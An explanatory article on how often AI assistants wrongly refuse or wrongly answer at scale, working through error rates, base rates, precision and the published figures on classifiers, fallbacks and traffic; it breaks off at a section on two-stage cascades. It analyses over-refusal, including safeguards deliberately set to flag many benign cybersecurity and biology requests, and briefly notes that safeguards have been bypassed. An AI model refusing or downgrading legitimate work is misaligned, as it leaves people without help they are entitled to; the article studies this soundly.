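# The arithmetic of per-query refusal when an AI answers billions of requests

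## What is counted when an AI refuses or answers a request?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a program that writes answers to whatever people type. It is built on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Most people ask for help with homework, code, letters or medical worries. A few ask for things the developer does not want to supply, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into somebody's computer. The developer therefore writes a policy on what the assistant may answer, and software applies it to each request, normally without human review.

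An AI assistant sometimes answers requests it should have refused and refuses requests that were fine. The chance of a mistake on any one request is small, but a public assistant handles so many requests that it still makes a large number of mistakes. That number depends partly on how one defines a request, a refusal and a mistake. Here, a request is a single message sent to the system for an answer, and a session is a whole conversation, which may contain many requests.

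### How a refusal comes about

A refusal can come from the model itself. Late in training, developers give the model example requests with good answers, then score the answers it produces and adjust it towards the high-scoring ones. Some of the good answers are refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's training traditionally treated each request as either safe, so the model should comply fully, or unsafe, so it should refuse.

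Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests because of their wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but is phrased like a violent question. When developers train a model harder to refuse violent questions, it may start refusing ordinary ones like this too. Researchers call this false refusal, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines as the mistaken rejection of harmless queries because of overly cautious safety training.

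A second layer, outside the model, is a classifier, a separate automated system that scores requests or answers and blocks those that score above a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built an early version. Staff wrote down which classes of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and which to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. With Claude's help, they generated many artificial requests and answers of both kinds, translated them into other languages, and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks (wordings that get past safeguards). They then trained one classifier to check what the user sends and another to check what the model writes back.

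On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, classifiers of this sort run on every request and on everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore set one off, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* points out.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whenever a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The company calls this a fallback, tells the user when it happens, and argues that it is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is surely right for most people, but someone who asked for the stronger model's answer did not get it, so a count of refusals should include fallbacks. Some flagged requests are still blocked with no fallback, such as attempts to extract the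 model's internal reasoning on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### The four outcomes

Two questions sort every request. Does the developer's policy forbid a full answer to it? And did the system answer?

| | Answered | Refused or downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Miss (false negative) | Correct refusal |
| Legitimate request | Correct answer | False refusal (false positive) |

Four rates follow from the table:

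- miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful requests
- recall = correct refusals ÷ all harmful requests, which is one minus the miss rate
- false-refusal rate = false refusals ÷ all legitimate requests
- precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

Unlike the other measures, precision combines both rows of the table, so it depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on how good the classifier is. Developers often publish a fifth number, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that a classifier marks, rightly or wrongly. It is popular because a computer can count flags, but a person has to judge how many were mistaken.

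In the table, "harmful" describes the request, not the sender. A request is harmful if the policy forbids a full answer to it, and malicious only if the sender also means to do harm with the answer. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse in the traditional way, two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for exactly the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. Whether or not the policy forbids giving those details, o3 put one of the two requests in the wrong column. The difference in wording is also poor evidence about the sender.

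In biology, the content of a request is an even weaker guide to the sender's intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Such requests are dual-use, meaning that they serve legitimate work but could also serve harm. As of August 2026, Fable 5 deliberately passed dual-use requests in virology and toxicology to a weaker model. A vaccine researcher whose request is passed on loses useful help, yet her request goes into the "correct refusal" cell because the policy covers it. Conversely, Anthropic warns that someone with bad intentions may disguise a dangerous task as routine research. If each question passes as legitimate under the policy, the table records only correct answers.

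A developer could therefore lower its false-refusal rate by widening what its policy prohibits, without giving any user a better answer. Readers need to know the policy behind a published rate to interpret it. In August, Anthropic instead rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to exempt benign uses, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing.

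The table also has no category for partial answers. Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose among a full answer, a refusal with alternatives, and a "safe completion", which stays at a general level. If a user asks about the methods of car thieves, a model under this policy may give a broad overview of commonly known ones. Whether that is an answer or a refusal depends on the counting rule. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) does not count any substantive answer as a refusal, even one with warnings. This rule would count a careful general answer to a harmful request as a miss, even if it contained nothing forbidden, and a watered-down answer to a legitimate request as a success.

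Averages can also hide inconsistent behaviour. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the underlying task fixed and varies the apparent intent of the prompt from benign through dual-use to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, and some reversed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. The two-by-two table is still useful, but each count depends on how partial answers are classified.

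### Two formulas and a worked example

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all requests that are harmful.

misses = volume × prevalence × miss rate

false refusals = volume × (1 − prevalence) × false-refusal rate

This example assumes round numbers: 1 billion requests a day, a prevalence of 1 harmful request in 100,000, a recall of 99% (so a miss rate of 1%) and a false-refusal rate of 0.05%. There are then 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10,000 harmful requests a day, and the system misses 1% of them, or 100. Nearly all requests are legitimate, and the system refuses 0.05% of the legitimate ones, or about 500,000 a day.

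| Assumed day | Answered | Refused or downgraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 999,490,005 | 499,995 | 999,990,000 |

Misses and false refusals change for different reasons. If harmful requests became twice as common, misses would double to 200 and false refusals would hardly change. If the false-refusal rate rose from 0.05% to 0.06%, another 100,000 legitimate requests a day would fail, but misses would stay the same. If traffic doubled while the safeguards and the share of harmful requests stayed the same, both totals would double.

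One of the assumed rates, 0.05%, matches a rate measured in practice. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The company made this measurement itself, on traffic outsiders cannot inspect, and the figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones. The developers tested the system on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figure provides little evidence about refusals on other subjects.

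The 99% figure is less certain. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Recall against one known technique is much narrower than recall against all harmful requests. In the 2025 tests of the early classifiers, 4.4% of 10,000 artificial bypass attempts succeeded. Unlike those prompts, most ordinary harmful requests are not designed to get past safeguards, but a 4.4% miss rate in the worked example would mean 440 misses a day instead of 100.

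The problem hardly arises when only a few vetted people use a system. If a hundred specialists each send ten requests a day, the assumed rates would produce one miss in about 27 years and one false refusal every other day, which a phone call to the developer could settle. Vetting should also make harmful requests much less prevalent than they are among the general public. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

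### Requests and sessions

Developers sometimes count sessions instead of requests. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This rate can't be compared directly with a flag rate of 0.05% of requests, because a long session gives a classifier many chances to fire.

Suppose every session holds 20 requests, and suppose flags are independent, so that each request has the same probability q of a flag whatever happened to the others. A session then gets through without any flag with probability (1 − q)^20. If 5% of sessions contain at least one flag,

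(1 − q)^20 = 0.95, so q = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

and about 0.26% of requests draw a flag. The conversion also runs the other way. A false-refusal rate of 0.05% per request, as in the worked example, puts at least one false refusal into about 1% of 20-request sessions.

The assumption that flags are independent is weak here. Flags very likely cluster, since someone who spends an afternoon on security work will ask about security repeatedly. According to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a user who switches back to the stronger model after a fallback may also trigger the same safeguard again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Given only the session figure, the share of flagged requests could be anywhere from 0.25%, if each flagged session contained exactly one flag, to 5%, if every request in those sessions was flagged.

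After an automatic switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. A user who does not switch back will get weaker answers to later requests that no classifier flagged, and a count of flags will not include those requests.

Comparisons over time need the same care. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its early classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the company said the difference was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with their own rate of 0.05% and call the new rate substantially lower. They may well be right, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the first figure is an increase in refusals across sampled conversations and the second is the share of queries flagged.

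### The same arithmetic in content moderation

Social media companies faced this problem of scale before AI companies did. In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, the technology journalist Mike Masnick (2019) argued that moderating content well at scale is impossible. Part of his argument is that a platform making 1 million moderation decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes 1,000 mistakes. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so the same accuracy would produce 350,000 mistakes a day on photos alone. Masnick calls the numbers illustrative, and he does not conclude that platforms should give up. He criticizes politicians and journalists who expect a standard nobody can reach and treat each mistake they find as proof of carelessness.

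Masnick also doubts that "accuracy" means much in this setting. At a conference, he and his colleagues asked a group of moderation specialists to judge eight cases, and the specialists did not agree unanimously on any of them. If experts also disagree over which requests to an AI assistant are harmful, they will disagree over which row of the table a request belongs in, and every rate computed from the table will depend on whose judgment is used.

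A second problem with a single accuracy figure is that a system with no safeguards can score higher than one that has them. The system in the worked example makes the right decision on 99.95% of requests. A system that refused nothing would be right on 99.999%, because it would be wrong only on the 10,000 harmful requests. Evaluators therefore have to count the two kinds of error separately and then decide how much each matters.

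In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that because enforcement at this scale will always involve error, the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Her opening example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to curb profiteering. Within about a month, reporters found that the ban was producing errors in both directions. Facebook's automated systems were obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, and scammers' mask advertisements were still running. Douek adds that platforms have options between removing a post and leaving it alone, such as labeling it or reducing its circulation. For an AI, passing a request to a weaker model is a similar intermediate option.

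Anthropic has openly made a choice of the kind Douek describes. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company writes that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It says it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch in order to miss fewer harmful requests. Douek also asks those who make such choices to be candid about their error rates, but the announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false-refusal rate for the system as a whole.

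## How many requests are there, and how many are malicious?

The worked example was based on 1 billion requests a day, 1 in 100,000 of them harmful. Real traffic is larger, and developers have published enough about it to estimate it roughly. The harmful share is much harder to estimate because someone has to recognize harmful requests before counting them.

### Counting the requests

In July 2025, ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*, which credits Axios. Seven months earlier, the daily total was about 1 billion. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives the same daily total for mid-2025 and reports more than 700 million weekly users.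 That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user.

ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). If they send as many messages each as users did in mid-2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day. It could well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. It could be lower if the newest users are more casual than the early ones.

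OpenAI's usage reports of May, June and August 2026 contain no daily total, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. Feedough, another statistics site, gives 3 billion a day across all products for August 2025. The wider range of products may explain the difference, but the 2.5 billion figure is better sourced.

For the other big assistants, the published figures mostly count users. Google announced in August 2026 that its Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*), and Meta AI had passed 1 billion by autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. TVN24, a Polish broadcaster, warns that these monthly figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in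 every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Claude has far fewer monthly users, about 56 million, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Finance.ua's *ChatGPT встановив рекорд*.

Google has published one number for Gemini that is close to a request count. The app generates more than 150 million images a day (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Multimedia accounts for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If images made up the same share of Gemini's requests, and each request produced one image, Gemini would handle about 1.9 billion requests a day. Both assumptions are shaky, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

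Consumer counts may also leave out a lot of traffic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only individual plans, and excludes business and education products and Codex, the company's coding agent. An agent carries out a task in many steps, so a single instruction from a person can lead it to send the model dozens more requests. Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but their share of requests could be far larger.

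Other companies' software also sends requests to the models through a programming interface, or API. Developers measure this traffic in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute earlier in 2026, and Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave more than 16 billion for its own models, up from 10 billion the previous quarter. OpenAI's figure comes to more than 21.6 trillion tokens a day. If the average request used 1,000 tokens, that would be about 22 billion requests a day. If it used 100,000, as it might when an agent rereads a large program at each step, it would be about 216 million. So the token count doesn't show whether the API receives far more requests than ChatGPT or far fewer.

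### Where estimates of prevalence come from

No staff could read 2.5 billion messages a day, so every estimate of the harmful share is indirect. Researchers outside the companies can start from two public chat logs from 2023 and 2024, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each contain about a million conversations that people had with chatbots on free websites. Anyone can download them and apply their own definition of a harmful request, which isn't possible with a company's private data. But the people in these logs were not typical users. Some came to see what they could provoke the models into saying, which inflates the harmful share, while anyone planning a real crime had good reason to avoid a site that publishes its conversations, which lowers it. The models were also far weaker than today's, so these logs are now mainly of historical interest.

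Developers can get better estimates by sampling their own traffic. These samples cover real users of the current product, but outsiders can't inspect them, and the company decides whom to include. OpenAI excluded banned users and users under 18 from its June 2026 analysis of how people's use grows after they sign up. That makes sense for a study of ordinary adoption, but a misuse estimate from the same sample would be too low, because banned users are the most likely to have sent malicious requests.

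A sample can also be too small to measure prevalence precisely. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, a random sample of 1 million contains about 10 harmful ones, and chance alone could make that 4 or 16. A company with billions of requests can draw a much bigger sample, but then it needs software to classify the requests in it, and the software will misclassify some.

Account bans and threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found and stopped, start from confirmed cases. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. Human review makes a ban better evidence of malice than an automated flag. However, the number of bans depends on detection and staffing as well as on the number of malicious users:

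bans = malicious accounts × share detected × share of those that reviewers ban

Suppose a developer with 1 billion users bans 10,000 accounts in a month. That is 1 account in 100,000. If detection and review together catch only a tenth of malicious accounts, the true figure is 1 in 10,000. If the developer doubles its review team and bans 20,000 accounts the next month, there may be no more malicious users than before. One person may also open several accounts, and a ban count doesn't show how many harmful requests each account sent. Threat reports are also biased, because developers naturally write up the most instructive or alarming cases. These reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how often.

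Researchers can use surveys to ask people about their intentions, but few people will admit to planning a crime, and careless answers may distort the results even more. Suppose 1 of 10,000 surveyed users has sought help with an attack. If 1% of respondents click through without reading, and half of those tick "yes", the results will include 50 false admissions and at most 1 true one. Surveys can work for common behaviour, such as cheating on homework, but not for something this rare.

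### Correcting for the classifier's own errors

Sorting a large sample of traffic requires a classifier. The share of requests it flags can differ from the share that is harmful, because it flags some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. If the classifier's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects for both kinds of error. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

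It follows from counting the two sources of flags. The classifier correctly flags a share of the harmful requests equal to its recall, and wrongly flags a share of the legitimate ones equal to its false-refusal rate (assuming that every flag leads to a refusal or a fallback):

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-refusal rate

Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flag rate − false-refusal rate) ÷ (recall − false-refusal rate)

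If a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-refusal rate of 1% flags 5% of traffic, the true share of malicious requests is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.5%. The correction is small because most of the flagged requests are malicious. If the false-refusal rate were 1.1%, the answer would still be about 4.4%.

The formula stops being useful when harmful requests are rarer than the classifier's mistakes. In the worked example, prevalence is 0.001% and the false-refusal rate is 0.05%, so the classifier flags 0.05099% of all requests. With no harmful requests at all, it would have flagged 0.05000%. The whole estimate rests on that difference of about 0.001 percentage points, and a small error in the assumed false-refusal rate swamps it:

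| Assumed false-refusal rate | Estimated harmful requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.045% | 6.1 |
| 0.050% (the true value) | 1.0 |
| 0.055% | −4.1 |

An error of one tenth in the false-refusal rate can make the estimate six times too high or push it below zero. To estimate prevalence to within about 20%, the developer would need to know the false-refusal rate to within 0.0002 percentage points. By the usual formula for sampling error, that would take a test on about 125 million requests already known to be legitimate, which is too many to check by hand.

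A better method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged requests and record what share are harmful. Prevalence is then the flag rate times that share, divided by recall. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, reviewers find that one in ten flagged requests is harmful, and recall is 99%, then prevalence is about 0.005%. This avoids the awkward subtraction but still requires a value for recall, which depends on how many harmful requests went unflagged. In the worked example, only 1 in every 10 million unflagged requests is harmful. A developer can instead measure recall on test prompts, provided that real harmful requests resemble them.

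A flag rate does at least set an upper limit on prevalence. If every flag were correct, prevalence would equal the flag rate divided by recall, and any false flags mean it is lower.

### Self-harm and mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of weekly users and of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society converted the user shares for suicidal thinking and for psychosis or mania into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The table does the same for emotional attachment, and converts the message shares into daily counts using a total of 2.5 billion messages a day.

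| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. If the shares had stayed the same as ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, the first row would now represent 1.8 million people a week and the second 840,000.

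The user shares are higher than the message shares because one message in a week is enough to count a person. With 800 million users sending 2.5 billion messages a day, the average user sends about 22 messages a week. The psychosis figures then imply that each person counted sends an average of about three such messages a week. The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures, because the user share (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

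OpenAI made these estimates from its own traffic, and nobody outside the company has been able to check them. The company calls them an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It also points out that, for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for psychosis and mania is also 1 in 10,000 messages. OpenAI does not give the detection system's error rates in the post or say whether it corrected the published shares for them. If the system wrongly flagged 0.005% of ordinary messages, half of the messages counted under psychosis and mania would be false positives.

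Two later OpenAI posts, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), contain no new shares. The May post does raise a problem for counting, because a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and those signs may be in a separate conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. A system that uses this context will find risky messages that a message-by-message count would miss, so the measured prevalence could rise even if users' behavior didn't change.

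Most messages in the table probably aren't harmful requests in the sense used here. A person who writes that they no longer want to live hasn't asked for anything the policy forbids, and a bare refusal would be a bad reply. ChatGPT should refuse a request for suicide instructions, but even then OpenAI trains it to steer the person towards safer responses and show local crisis resources. The October post doesn't separate requests for instructions from other expressions of distress, so its 0.05% figure is much better evidence of how many messages need care than of how many call for a refusal.

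Judging whether a model has responded well to a suicidal message is harder than counting refusals. OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental-health conversations, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. So a developer could know exactly how many suicidal messages it receives and still be unsure how many it has handled badly.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

The October 2025 post has no category for weapons or hacking. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it may explore whether its methods for recognizing risk from context could also help with biology and cyber safety.

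The 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers loosely limits how common harmful requests can be. If the classifiers catch 99% of harmful requests, the ceiling on prevalence is about 1 in 2,000. If they catch only half, it is 1 in 1,000. The flag rate doesn't set a floor, since nearly all the flags could be mistakes. The worked example's 1 in 100,000 is one-fiftieth of the lower ceiling. The evidence is compatible with that figure, and also with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

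The available figure for cyberattacks is even less precise. At launch, fallbacks occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but that figure combines cybersecurity with biology and chemistry, and it includes harmless requests caught by Anthropic's deliberate safety margin. Biology fallbacks later fell 85% after the rules changed, though users' intentions had not. The number of fallbacks therefore depends heavily on which requests Anthropic chooses to restrict, and it doesn't measure how many people want to do harm.

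None of these numbers measures how many requests are malicious. Malicious requests are only some of the harmful ones, so an upper limit on the share of requests that are harmful is also an upper limit on the share that are malicious. How far the malicious share falls below that limit is unknown and probably varies a lot by subject.

### Why prevalence changes

Even a perfect measurement of prevalence would soon go out of date, because the harmful share of requests can change when only ordinary use changes. If every user sent 50% more messages, as people do on average after six months on ChatGPT, and all the extra messages were harmless, prevalence would fall by a third while the number of harmful requests stayed the same. A developer that reported only prevalence would then give the impression that misuse was declining.

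A change in who uses the product has a similar effect. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. If the 400 million additional users were half as likely to send a harmful request as the earlier ones, overall prevalence would have dropped by a sixth without anyone changing their behaviour. The makeup of the user base is changing. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. The share of messages from people over 35 has also grown in almost every country.

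Countries also differ in what people use ChatGPT for. In Brazil and Colombia, more than one message in ten involves multimedia, compared with 7.8% worldwide, according to OpenAI's August report. These data do not measure misuse, but harmful requests probably vary between countries too. A worldwide average may therefore be a bad estimate for any one country.

Differences between products are probably larger. Someone in distress is much more likely to write to a chatbot than to a coding agent, whereas a request to find a way into a computer network fits a coding agent's work. OpenAI notes that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. If so, hacking requests are likely to move with it, and their share of ChatGPT traffic could fall even while OpenAI received more of them overall.

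The share of requests that are malicious should also rise as models become more useful to attackers. A criminal gains little from a model that writes broken code and will soon stop using it. Once a model can find real software flaws, a criminal has reason to ask for them many times in different words. Attackers can also choose between models, so they should favor those with the best answers and the weakest safeguards. This is inferred from incentives rather than measured, but it makes last year's share a risky estimate for a new model. A more capable model may face a larger share of harmful requests from the day it is released, when its developer has no traffic from which to estimate that share.

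## Why can most refusals be mistaken when malicious requests are rare?

The share of requests that are harmful affects the number of misses and largely determines a system's precision, the share of its refusals that are correct. In the worked example, the system catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses only 0.05% of legitimate ones, but only 9,900 of its 509,895 daily refusals are correct. The other 98% are mistakes, because there are about 100,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

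### Precision at different levels of prevalence

Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for working back from evidence to its likely cause. Here the evidence is a refusal, and the question is how likely it is that the refused request was harmful:

P(harmful, given refused) = P(refused, given harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(refused)

The left side is precision. On the right, P(refused, given harmful) is recall and P(harmful) is prevalence. P(refused) is the flag rate, which combines correct and mistaken refusals. Writing out both parts gives

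precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-refusal rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the worked example, correct refusals are 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.00099% of all requests, and mistaken refusals are about 0.05%. Precision is therefore 0.00099 ÷ 0.05099, or 1.9%. The next table keeps recall at 99% and the false-refusal rate at 0.05% and varies only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Correct refusals per billion requests | False refusals per billion requests | Precision |
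|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990,000 | 499,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 | 499,950 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,900 | 499,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 990 | 499,999 | 0.2% |

The number of false refusals hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct refusals falls tenfold with each row. The same software could therefore be right in two out of three refusals in one product and only one in 500 in another.

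The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

correct refusals ÷ false refusals = (harmful requests ÷ legitimate requests) × (recall ÷ false-refusal rate)

The last factor is 0.99 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,980. A refusal is strong evidence that a request is harmful, because it multiplies the odds by 1,980. But the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a refusal raises them to only about 1 to 50. A developer that banned everyone its classifier flagged would mostly ban innocent people, which is a good reason to have a person review the conversation first.

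Catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. To improve it much, the false-refusal rate has to fall. For half of all refusals to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the system could wrongly refuse only about 1 legitimate request in 100,000, one-fiftieth of the rate in the worked example. For 90% to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about 1 in 900,000.

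### The same problem in network security

Computer security researchers met this problem long before public AI assistants existed. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson published a paper on the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, the use of software to spot break-ins from a computer system's records. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's error rate and forget how rare break-ins are. Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

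Axelsson illustrated the fallacy with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Suppose the test also catches every case. Among a million people, it finds all 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 who are healthy, so a person with a positive result has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies the example to malicious commands, which an intruder types to turn a computer's own tools against it. The detector's developers found far more false positives than they had expected, and later attributed this to the base-rate fallacy. They recommend accepting the false alarms and having analysts review them, because tuning the detector to raise fewer alarms risks missing real attacks.

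That advice is hard to apply to an AI assistant. A security alarm goes to an analyst, who can dismiss it before it inconveniences anyone, but a refusal goes straight to the user. There are also too many refusals to check. At one minute each, reviewing the 509,895 refusals in the worked example would take more than 1,000 people a full eight-hour day.

### Why good test scores can mislead

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that refuses nothing is more accurate than the one in the worked example. Precision depends on the mix of requests in the test. Researchers often use a much higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic contains, because a realistic sample of 100,000 prompts might include only one harmful prompt.

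Suppose researchers test the system from the worked example on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 legitimate prompts. It correctly refuses 4,950 and wrongly refuses two or three, so its measured precision is 99.95%. On real traffic, with the same error rates, its precision is 1.9%.

The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall into one number, has the same problem. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

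The system in the worked example has an F1 score of 99.5% on the half-harmful test and 3.8% on real traffic. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives F1 scores of 79% to 83% for two classifiers on two public test sets. Readers can use these scores to compare classifiers on the same prompts, but not to work out how many refusals would be mistaken in a live product.

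Suppose a classifier has 80% precision and 80% recall on a test in which a tenth of the prompts are harmful. Among 1,000 prompts, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. If only 1 in 100,000 prompts were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would be right in only about 1 in 2,800 of its flags. Developers should therefore publish recall and the false-refusal rate separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of prevalence.

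### Anthropic's figures from real traffic

For its early classifiers, Anthropic searched for the thresholds that caught the most bypass attempts while keeping false positives below fixed limits. One limit was a false-positive rate of 5% on single requests from WildChat, a public chat log. That limit would allow up to 50 million false refusals per billion requests, although the rates on Claude's own traffic turned out to be lower.

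| Version | Rate on Claude traffic | Per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all weapons topics | about 44% refused | 440 million |
| 2025 improved version, all weapons topics | about 1.74% refused | 17.4 million |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 3.8 million |
| 2026 production version | 0.05% flagged | 500,000 |

The first three rows come from *Constitutional Classifiers*. "All weapons topics" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic made the prototype very strict before inviting outsiders to attack it, and describes the prototype's refusal rate as impractically high. The 0.38 figure is per conversation, and the figure in the last row is per query.

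Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that. This is probably the fairer comparison, although the two systems guarded different Claude models and so handled different traffic. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed less compute, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt.

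Anthropic's announcement also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it includes correct flags too. How far the false-refusal rate lies below it depends on precision. The flag rate is the bottom half of the Bayes formula, so

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ flag rate

With a recall of 99% and a flag rate of 0.05%, precision is about 2% if 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, 20% if 1 in 10,000 is, and 99% if 1 in 2,000 is. Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate but not the precision, and their flag rate is compatible with all three figures. Anthropic could measure precision to within about 5 percentage points by having people who know the policy read a random sample of just 400 flags.

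### How a two-stage cascade works

One way to reduce false refusals is to get a second opinion before refusing. A powerful classifier is expensive to run on every request, so developers let a cheap one decide which requests it needs to see. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Anthropic's production version works as follows:

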